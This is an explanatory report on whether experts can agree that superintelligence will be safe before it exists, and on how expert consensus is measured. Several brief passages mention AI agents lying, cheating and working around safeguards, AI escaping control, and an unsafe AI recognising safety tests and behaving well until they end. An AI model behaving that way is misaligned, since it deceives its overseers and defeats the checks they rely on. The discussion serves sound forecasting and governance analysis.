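# Whether experts can agree on how to make AI more capable safely before the most capable systems exist, and how to forecast it

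## The question and why it matters

Experts in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone can build much more capable AI systems safely, and some proposals would delay further development until they agree. The best known is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive work, until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support for going ahead.

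The first signers of the call to ban superintelligence were an unusually varied group. They included Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the same month, lists eight Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

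The current number of signatures is unclear. The Statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website gives 134,015 for the same text. One of the counters may be out of date. Members of the public can sign, so neither total is good evidence of what AI researchers think.

The condition about scientific consensus requires experts to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Nobody can test one before it exists, so the experts would have to base their agreement on theory, engineering arguments and experiments on weaker systems. If they cannot reach that kind of agreement in advance, the prohibition is permanent in practice, whatever its signers intended. The prohibition protects nobody, however, if experts can talk themselves into agreement on thin evidence. Its effect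 therefore depends on a factual question about how experts behave.

Public support for developing superintelligence may also depend on whether experts agree. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll that the institute released with the Statement. In it, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result, but if the poll is roughly right, much of the public wants scientists to agree first.

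Critics objected to this condition at once. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the early exchanges. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said that he would have stayed silent had the text simply opposed superintelligence forever, but that a ban "until proven safe" worried him: "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed, in practice". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that reformers demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. The analogy supports Tegmark's general point that a demand can come before its details. It helps less with the exit condition because, unlike a plain ban, a ban that ends when experts agree needs somebody to decide when they have agreed. On proof, thezvi, who signed the Statement,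 concedes that nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic standard is to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

The idea has since spread well beyond one petition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, repeats the condition with one small change. According to the text on *Say No To Reckless AI*, the Declaration requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 Statement has "will be". If experts agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that companies in a hurry would use it, that would satisfy the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's.

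Governments and UN officials have begun to discuss similar conditions. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries in September 2026 to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. The institute shares Türk's aim. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in the same month 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

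### The terms, and where AI stands

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Alignment is the work of making its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable and badly aligned, and most of the worry about superintelligence concerns that combination.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, though people disagree about where it begins. The Statement describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch announcement, Hardin uses "most cognitive tasks", a lower threshold that would make the prohibition apply earlier.

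A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Among well-known figures in the field, it ranges from about 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. They still fall short of AGI as defined here. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects. In November, Anthropic reported that its latest model's work was at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of them, up from 2.5% for the best system thirteen months earlier.

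### Four things experts might agree on

"Experts agree" can mean that they accept a risk as real, rank the same research as most important, endorse the same safety practices, or judge a specific plan safe enough to go ahead with. Each kind of agreement is harder to reach than the one before, and people who argue about consensus often switch between them.

The usual evidence that experts agree the risk is real is a single sentence from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of two frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, agreed with their best-known academic critics. The sentence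 is 22 words long and proposes no remedy, which is a large part of why they could all sign it.

Experts who agree that the stakes are high can still disagree about what to study. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed on far more than he had expected, including that civilisation needs a workable plan for a transformed world. They disagreed about how well future AIs are likely to treat people, and about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. Someone who thinks the good behaviour of today's models will carry over to much stronger ones has reason to study and extend whatever produces it, while someone who thinks it will not should focus on methods that would work on an AI with bad intentions.

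Researchers have at times agreed on a broad research agenda. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, with a twelve-page document setting them out. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page records 11,251 signatures. Signing the letter did not commit a researcher to any view about how an AI company should conduct itself. The institute addressed conduct separately, with a 2017 conference and the Asilomar AI Principles, which drew 5,720 signatures, about half as many. The drop is weak evidence of dissent, since signature counts depend heavily on publicity, but it does show that support for the research agenda did not automatically extend to rules of conduct.

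Support for particular practices came later and looks strong. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, asked 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society what AGI companies should do. The experts overwhelmingly backed assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, limits on how customers may use a model, and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). The sample is small. A more basic limit is that these practices are mostly ways of finding out how dangerous a system is, so two experts can support them all and still disagree completely about which results should stop a company from continuing.

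Experts disagree about the plan itself. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the course taken by Anthropic, a company that presents itself as unusually careful. The dispute was over whether anyone should be pursuing AI that builds itself, not over audits or red teaming.

The same split appears within individuals. Altman signed the extinction sentence, but he had criticised the institute's open letter of two months earlier, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but The Decoder judged that it had no effect on the industry's pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic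 risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines two different plans, so it does not show that a majority supports either one.

The 2025 Statement requires experts to agree that a particular thing will go safely, which is the hardest kind of agreement. Forecasts about expert opinion often concern an easier kind. In 2020, for example, the safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated how long AGI researchers would take to accept safety concerns. Even if researchers are likely to accept those concerns, they may be unlikely to agree on a plan.

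### Three deadlines

When experts need to agree matters as much as what they agree on. The strictest deadline is before AGI. It suits anyone who thinks the first AGI could escape control or design its successors faster than people can check them. Aguirre takes roughly this view, calling for licences that require companies to guarantee safety before development starts. Experts working to this deadline can learn only from systems that are sub-human in the sense that matters for AGI, and must argue about how far the lessons apply to AGI itself.

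A looser deadline is one year after AGI arrives, when researchers would have an AGI to examine and possibly to help them. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, chose this deadline for *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a forecasting question he opened on Manifold in March 2025.

The Statement itself sets the last of the three deadlines, which is before superintelligence. This deadline may not give experts much extra time. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence could follow within months, and a consensus that forms a year after AGI would come too late. If superintelligence takes a decade to follow, experts would have years to work with human-level systems first.

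Forecasters disagree about when the most capable systems will exist. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Company leaders tend to predict early dates. Altman said in September 2025 that superintelligence could come within five years, according to SpaceDaily, and Meta's chief warned that it "is arriving", according to a November 2026 Common Dreams headline (*Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). People who sell AI have reasons to predict that superintelligence will come soon, but Kokotajlo, who wants the race slowed, expects it sooner than Altman did.

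Even the long end of that range is short by the standards of science. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. AI also changes while people are measuring it. Cotra gives the example of a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test the tools of late 2025, the design broke down because participants who dreaded working without AI dropped out or switched tasks.

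Cotra is nonetheless fairly hopeful. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Because this evidence accumulates as fast as the technology advances, Cotra thinks consensus might keep pace. That seems plausible for agreement that the risk is real. But Cotra has in mind a consensus "robust enough to motivate serious technical standards", which means agreement about practices. More examples of AI agents misbehaving could well produce that, but they would do much less to convince experts that a particular plan for building a superintelligence will work.

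## What counts as expert consensus and how it is measured

An expert consensus is agreement on a claim by a large share of a group of experts, where the claim, the share and the group are all stated. Anyone who reports a consensus has chosen a group, a share and a wording for the claim, often without saying so. A different choice can change whether there is a consensus, even if no expert changes their mind.

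### Who counts as an expert

Suppose 1,000 people do AI research and 200 of them know the arguments about AI safety well. A pollster asks everyone whether an advanced AI could resist shutdown. Of the 200 who know the arguments well, 140 (70%) say yes. Of the other 800, 320 (40%) say yes. The pollster can truthfully report either that a large majority of informed experts think it could, or that only 46% of AI researchers do.

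Whether a survey shows consensus can depend on which experts are counted. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest and 35% of the whole sample. If a consensus against the claim required two-thirds of experts not to agree with it, the informed group would meet the threshold with 85% and the full sample would just miss it with 65%. However, the informed group had only about 26 people, so the 15% is roughly four of them, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

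Field suspects that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If so, the informed minority is the better group to ask. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so polling those who know the safety arguments partly selects for people who found them worth pursuing. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had also come through a single fellowship programme.

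In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) argue for surveying a broad group because small groups of specialists are prone to echo chambers, and because people have used the idea of a "true expert" to shut out important voices. They collected 6,807 answers from scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries on whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Field made little difference, with 93.5% of physicists agreeing, compared with 93.2% of the whole sample. But this was a basic and much-publicised fact, and the result may not hold for technical questions about controlling AI.

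Practical limits can also determine who counts as an expert. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, mainly because few of them have public email addresses. That omission is tolerable in most sciences, but in AI it would exclude the people who build frontier models.

### What share must agree

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, rejects the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's view that a single dissenting expert is enough to deny a consensus. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet universities teach it as fact and doctors treat patients on that basis. Unanimity is a poor test in any large field. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

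It is harder to say how far below 100% the threshold should be. In the COVID-19 survey, 6.8% of respondents did not agree with a claim that is about as secure as recent science gets. Vickers and colleagues suggest several reasons besides real doubt: some scientists think nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, some enjoy being contrary, and some click carelessly. They propose treating about 93% as a baseline, so that a later survey with the same method and similar wording would not need to exceed it to show a solid consensus. McCluskey's forecasting question uses two thresholds, two-thirds and 90%. If most of the missing 7% is noise of this kind, the 90% threshold leaves only about three percentage points for genuine dissent.

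Pollsters also have to decide how to count "neutral" answers. *Could it be aliens?* (Vickers, 2026) describes two polls of astrobiologists taken within days of much-publicised announcements in 2025. After researchers reported possible traces of life on the planet K2-18b, 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life and 28.0% were neutral. After NASA announced a possible sign of past life in a Martian rock, 15.1% agreed and 40.3% were neutral. Dropping the neutral answers raises agreement to about 9% in the first poll and 25% in the second.

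The biggest change between the two polls was in strong disagreement, which fell from 35.1% to 11.1%. Both polls clearly fell short of a majority, so anyone looking only for a majority would have missed that the community had become much more open to the idea. Opinion on AI might also move a long way before it crosses any threshold.

### What exactly they agree on

Small changes of wording can matter more than the choice of threshold. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% of scientists agreed with the original COVID-19 statement. Vickers and colleagues then surveyed scientists there again with a new Spanish version, which replaced "beyond reasonable doubt" with the claim that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The wording is a much more likely explanation than a real change of mind about viruses, though the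 two groups of respondents were not identical.

Coda Story reports that an earlier pilot went worse and produced nearly worthless data. A question about the colour of grass led scientists to argue about whether colour is a property of objects at all.

Vague wording can make people appear to agree when they don't. Miller cites the consensus document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, which let each delegation interpret key terms such as "reproductive rights" in its own way. "Safely and controllably" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* has the same weakness. One researcher might take it to mean a chance of catastrophe below one in a million, and another a chance below one in twenty. Both could sign a declaration that superintelligence is safe, even though their thresholds differ by a factor of 50,000.

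### Signatures and surveys

Signed statements are the easiest evidence to collect and among the hardest to interpret, because they show that many people hold a view but not how many would have refused to sign. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered signatures from more than 1,000 scientists who doubt it, using a definition of a scientist that includes surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues point out that the world has at least ten million scientists by a definition that broad, so the list is compatible with 99.99% agreement on evolution. Open letters about AI have the same limitation, even when their signers are right.

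A survey does have a denominator, but most of the people in it usually don't answer. Vickers and colleagues got a 33.9% response rate by having a colleague at each institution send a very short email with a single question. They list comparable surveys of scientists with rates between 7% and 25%. Scientists who don't answer may think differently from those who do, which would bias the result. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 answers and 93.2% by the end, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. If people who needed a reminder were more doubtful than people who answered at once, those who never answered may be even more doubtful.

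The main advantage of this method is speed. In a separate poll of astrobiologists, the result after 72 hours was within about two points of the final one. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027 in C-SCOPE, the polling centre at Durham University that grew out of the project. A standing network like this could poll AI researchers on the same question every few months, which would suit a field that moves faster than a traditional review.

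### Negotiated reports and Delphi studies

Some bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the former consensus programme of the US National Institutes of Health, bring experts together to write down what they agree on. Readers of such a report cannot tell how much argument went into it. Miller describes how the geneticists who drafted *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a 1956 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, hid their sharp disagreement about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

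Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* summarises a more basic complaint about consensus conferences from the philosopher Miriam Solomon. She argues that a consensus statement is premature if the evidence is too weak and redundant if it is already clear. A conference helps only between those two points, and the Institutes usually held theirs outside that period. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such meetings can answer questions on the border of science and policy that ordinary research never takes up. Their reply has some force for AI, because whether a system is safe enough to build is one of those questions.

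Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, warn against making scientific consensus a condition for action. They argue that science may be unable to meet this standard, and that requiring it puts pressure on legitimate dissenters to keep quiet. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the action that has to wait is building the system, so a demanding standard would at least err on the side of delay. The pressure on dissenters would be more worrying, because they would be the experts who still thought the plan unsafe.

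A Delphi study surveys experts in several anonymous rounds, letting them see each other's answers and reasons and revise their own. It is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others, and the repeated rounds clear up differences in ratings that arise only because experts understood a definition differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds on 24 kinds of risk.

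A Delphi study helps to create the agreement it measures. Experts who move towards the group's answer may have learned something, or may simply doubt themselves after seeing that their answer is unusual. The researchers must also decide how close answers must be to count as consensus. Requiring 90% of experts to fall within one point of the median is less strict than it sounds, because on a five-point scale that band can include three of the five possible answers. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who gave a risk the same rating may have pictured quite different routes to the harm.

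### Reading consensus from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted a measure that did not depend on asking anybody. Their method, set out in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), borrows an idea from Bruno Latour, another sociologist, who compared a settled fact to a black box: researchers use it without looking inside again. If that is right, the camps in a literature should matter less and less as a question closes. In outline, the method works like this:

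1. Collect the papers on one question, for instance whether coffee causes cancer, and sort them by period.
2. Treat each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points.
3. Have an algorithm divide the network into communities, groups of papers that cite each other more than chance would predict.
4. Measure how much these divisions matter to the whole network. The basic quantity is modularity, the share of links that stay inside communities minus the share that would do so if papers cited at random.
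5. Repeat this for each period and see whether the divisions fade.

In a literature with two camps of equal size and activity, random citation would keep half of all links inside a camp. If 90% actually stay inside, modularity is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4. If that share later drops to 60%, modularity falls to 0.1 and the camps have nearly dissolved. A drop at least this large occurred in research on the journal impact factor, where modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s as the subject consolidated, according to *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*.

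Shwed and Bearman tried the method on six claims that scientists now regard as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, internal divisions became less important as consensus formed. Shwed and Bearman also applied the method to two questions then in dispute, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the MMR vaccine is linked to autism.

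*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes the different paths these cases followed as spiral, cyclical and flat. Climate research spiralled, with each answer quickly leading to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical, returning repeatedly to the same question. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. The flat case matters for AI because it shows that a public controversy can continue even when there is little division among researchers.

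In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats every citation as friendly, although scientists also cite papers to attack them. Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the method, and that separating friendly from hostile citations would require expert judgment, the source of bias they were trying to avoid. That is a good reason to avoid such judgments, but it does not show that hostile citations are rare enough to ignore. If each side in a fierce dispute constantly cited the other, the network could look united.

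Modularity also changes for reasons other than disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* covers two decades of HIV/AIDS research in two journals, over which modularity generally rose. Specialisation is a likelier explanation for the rise than disagreement, since researchers were hardly losing confidence that HIV causes AIDS during those years. Modularity fell abruptly when the journals began to put discipline-like labels on their articles.

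The method has a further problem in AI safety, where much of the argument takes place in blog posts and company reports, which academic citation databases cover poorly. As Vickers and colleagues note, the exact statement one cares about may also not appear in the literature at all. The statement "This plan for building a superintelligence will work" probably won't appear there until very late.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

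Even an accurately measured consensus can be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller traces the error to several unrelated causes that happened to favor the acid theory. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients took for years, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to support the bacterial theory, and later shared a Nobel Prize with Robin Warren.

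Miller's general answer is that a consensus deserves trust when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. That means ruling out three rivals: the experts were lucky, something systematically misled them, or they agreed for reasons unconnected with the truth, as the geneticists did in 1956. Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make the rivals unlikely:

- **Social calibration.** The experts mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence.
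- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all seem to point to the same conclusion.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer and interests.

The diversity condition is the most disputed. Miller defends it with a thought experiment in which every type of study, from epidemiology to chemistry, shows passive smoking to be harmless, and scientists agree. If it then emerged that tobacco companies had paid for all the research, the evidence would look just as varied, but we would no longer trust the agreement. Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, objects that what matters is whether experts consider all the evidence and assess it rigorously, and that too much diversity can make rigorous assessment harder. Stegenga may be right in principle, but an outsider can check who paid a researcher far more easily than whether the researcher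 weighed the evidence well. For AI, this suggests that an agreement among employees of frontier developers should carry much less weight than one that includes people with nothing to gain from a launch.

The philosopher Peter Vickers, who led the COVID-19 survey, proposes a simpler test in *What is future-proof science?* (2022). He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact, and that community is large, international and diverse. He contends that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. In a summary on OUPblog, he adds that the consensus must be "born of scientific labour", which rules out mere shared assumption.

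The historical evidence for the rule is weaker than it sounds, because nobody polled the scientists of earlier centuries. A defender of the rule can say that any consensus that collapsed had never reached 95%, or that the community was too narrow. Vickers argues this way about continental drift, with some justification, since American, British and Australian scientists long dismissed the idea while South Africans were more open to it. But there is no fixed threshold for a "diverse" community, so it is hard to know in advance whether one qualifies. In Vickers's own poll, only 93.2% agreed that a virus causes COVID-19, although the wording "beyond reasonable doubt" may have put off people who would call it a fact.

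Vickers presents the criteria as sufficient for an established fact, so a claim that fails them may still be true. They also fit the question about superintelligence poorly, because scientists call something a fact after testing it. A forecast that an unbuilt machine will behave well could be quite probable without counting as a fact. If the Statement's "broad scientific consensus" meant Vickers's standard, it probably could not be reached before the machine existed.

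### Why independent errors matter

The oldest mathematical reason for trusting a majority is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. The theorem applies when each member of a group has the same probability, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

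Condorcet's result depends on both assumptions. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Accuracy that low is a real possibility on questions outside anyone's experience. If 100 members copy the other one, who is right 60% of the time, the group is also right only 60% of the time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the same point about a guru with blind followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Miller notes that it is unclear how to judge whether either assumption holds in real cases.

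Experts are rarely either fully independent or mere copies of each other, so it helps to measure the ground in between. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, that their errors all have the same variance *v*, and that any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

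*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Asking more people barely helps, since this result cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. The 0.3 is illustrative and was not measured among AI experts. Still, AI researchers learn the same methods, read the same papers and study the same few families of models, so a correlation well above zero seems likely. On a question about superintelligence, they would also share one large source of error, because all their evidence comes from weaker systems.

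The arithmetic shows how to apply Miller's diversity condition. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 count as about 6.9 independent opinions, about twice as many as the hundred with a correlation of 0.3. A pollster who wants to know whether a plan is safe would therefore learn more by adding a few people from a different discipline than by adding another thousand from the same conferences.

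The evidence is mixed on whether experts should confer before giving their judgments. Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite studies in which discussion made groups more extreme, and prefer to combine judgments that people form separately. Jürgen Habermas cites others in which open debate led people towards the truth. These findings could both be right, because discussion can correct individual mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike. A sensible compromise is to record each expert's private answer before discussion and publish it alongside the final one, so readers can see how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

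## How scientific communities come to agree

Scientists usually reach agreement in four steps. They put forward competing claims, agree on how to test them, and gather evidence until it outweighs their different starting beliefs. Then an institution states the result. The dispute over stomach ulcers followed these steps. Marshall and Warren's bacterial theory competed with the acid theory, and both sides accepted clinical trials as a test. The trials found that ulcers came back far less often in patients who had been cleared of the infection with antibiotics. In 1994 a consensus conference at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. This was twelve years after Marshall and Warren first grew the bacterium, even though the disease was common and doctors could treat it with existing drugs.

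### How much evidence it takes

The third step is the easiest to quantify. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, a person multiplies their odds on the claim by this ratio.

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan for building a superintelligence is safe, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The first expert starts at odds of 1 to 1, so to reach 90% they need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9. The second starts at odds of 1 to 99, so they need a ratio of 9 × 99 = 891.

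If the plan passes several independent tests, each with a ratio of 3, the ratios multiply. Two tests give a combined ratio of 9, which is enough for the first expert. The second expert needs seven tests, because six give 729, which is just short of enough.

| Tests passed | Combined ratio | Expert who starts at 50% | Expert who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
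| 4 | 81 | 98.8% | 45% |
| 6 | 729 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 99.95% | 95.7% |

The sceptic needs a ratio 99 times as large, but only three and a half times as many tests. Different starting beliefs are therefore a fairly small obstacle to agreement when good tests are easy to run. A single warning event, meaning an incident or experiment that makes a risk visible to experts who had doubted it, could have a large enough ratio to convince them of the danger.

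The gap between the two experts also widens before it closes, from 49 percentage points at the start to 82 after two tests. A survey taken then would show a deeply divided field, even though the experts agree on what every test means and are on course to agree about the plan.

### When experts read the same test differently

These calculations fail if the experts disagree about what a test result means. Suppose a safe plan always passes a test and an unsafe one passes a third of the time, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. The sceptic may suspect that a capable but unsafe AI would recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. If the sceptic is sure of this, safe and unsafe plans are equally likely to pass, so the ratio is 1 and no number of tests will change the sceptic's view.

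Mere suspicion does almost as much damage. Let *q* be the probability an expert gives to an unsafe system seeing through every test. After *n* passes, the combined ratio is

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/3ⁿ)

which can never exceed 1/*q*. If both experts set *q* at 10%, the ratio cannot rise above 10. The first expert still reaches 90%, after four tests instead of two. The second never gets past about 9%, however many tests the plan passes. To reach 90%, the second would have to put *q* below 1 in 891, or about 0.11%.

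The sceptic then learns almost nothing from more tests of the same kind. Evidence about whether an AI can fool the tests would be much more useful, because it would lower *q* itself.

Earlier theorems showed that people who see the same endless stream of evidence will eventually agree, provided they know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those probabilities can leave a substantial disagreement that no amount of evidence removes. They also worked out when a little uncertainty causes only a little disagreement.

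Experts may also distrust the people who ran the test. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) modifies a standard model of a research community in which scientists tend to end up accepting the same theory. When the scientists in the model treat each other's evidence as uncertain, the community can split into lasting camps. This kind of distrust arose in the long dispute over Lyme disease, where some researchers stopped trusting their colleagues' results. It is easy to imagine in frontier AI too, because much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it.

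### Aumann's theorem

A result in game theory seems to rule out lasting disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from the same beliefs, revise them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for it. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence.

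Sharing opinions can bring experts to agree because an honest colleague's opinion is itself evidence. Suppose two experts each think a plan is 50% likely to be safe, and each privately runs a test that a safe plan passes three times in four and an unsafe plan one time in four. One sees a pass and moves to 75%, while the other sees a fail and moves to 25%. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 50%.

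Real experts meet none of the conditions. They start from different beliefs, so someone who hears a p(doom) of 25% can't tell whether the speaker saw a failed test or was already pessimistic. They don't revise their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. They also can't be sure that a stated p(doom) is sincere, particularly if the speaker is promoting a company or running a campaign.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that people will give the same probability. If someone flips two coins, shows one to each of two experts, and asks whether the coins match, both experts will say 50%. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, so they agree without finding out whether the coins match, though they could have settled the question by showing each other their coins. Experts who publish only their probabilities could end up in the same position, so they should publish the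 underlying results too.

### Why science is slow

Scientists can't rely on shared starting beliefs or on everyone's sincerity, so they restrict what counts as evidence. In *Science and speculation* (May 2026), an essay about this restriction, Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is evidence in the Bayesian sense. Scientists have similarly conservative norms, such as peer review, reproducibility and preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it). These norms account for people's biases and conflicts of interest.

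The benefit is a body of facts that people accept regardless of what they believed before. Cotra argues that people will never agree on subtle questions of prior belief, but that science lets them agree on "where the giant likelihood ratios lie". In the example above, that means evidence strong enough to change the view of someone who starts at 1%.

The drawback is that science reaches the truth much more slowly than a perfect Bayesian would, and than some far-sighted individuals did. Cotra's example is the long delay between Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of global warming and a consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990.

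Cotra's figure of about eighty years for the consensus is rough. Her footnote for this history cites a conversation with ChatGPT, and a historian could defend a later date because the 1990 report predicted that scientists would need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally.

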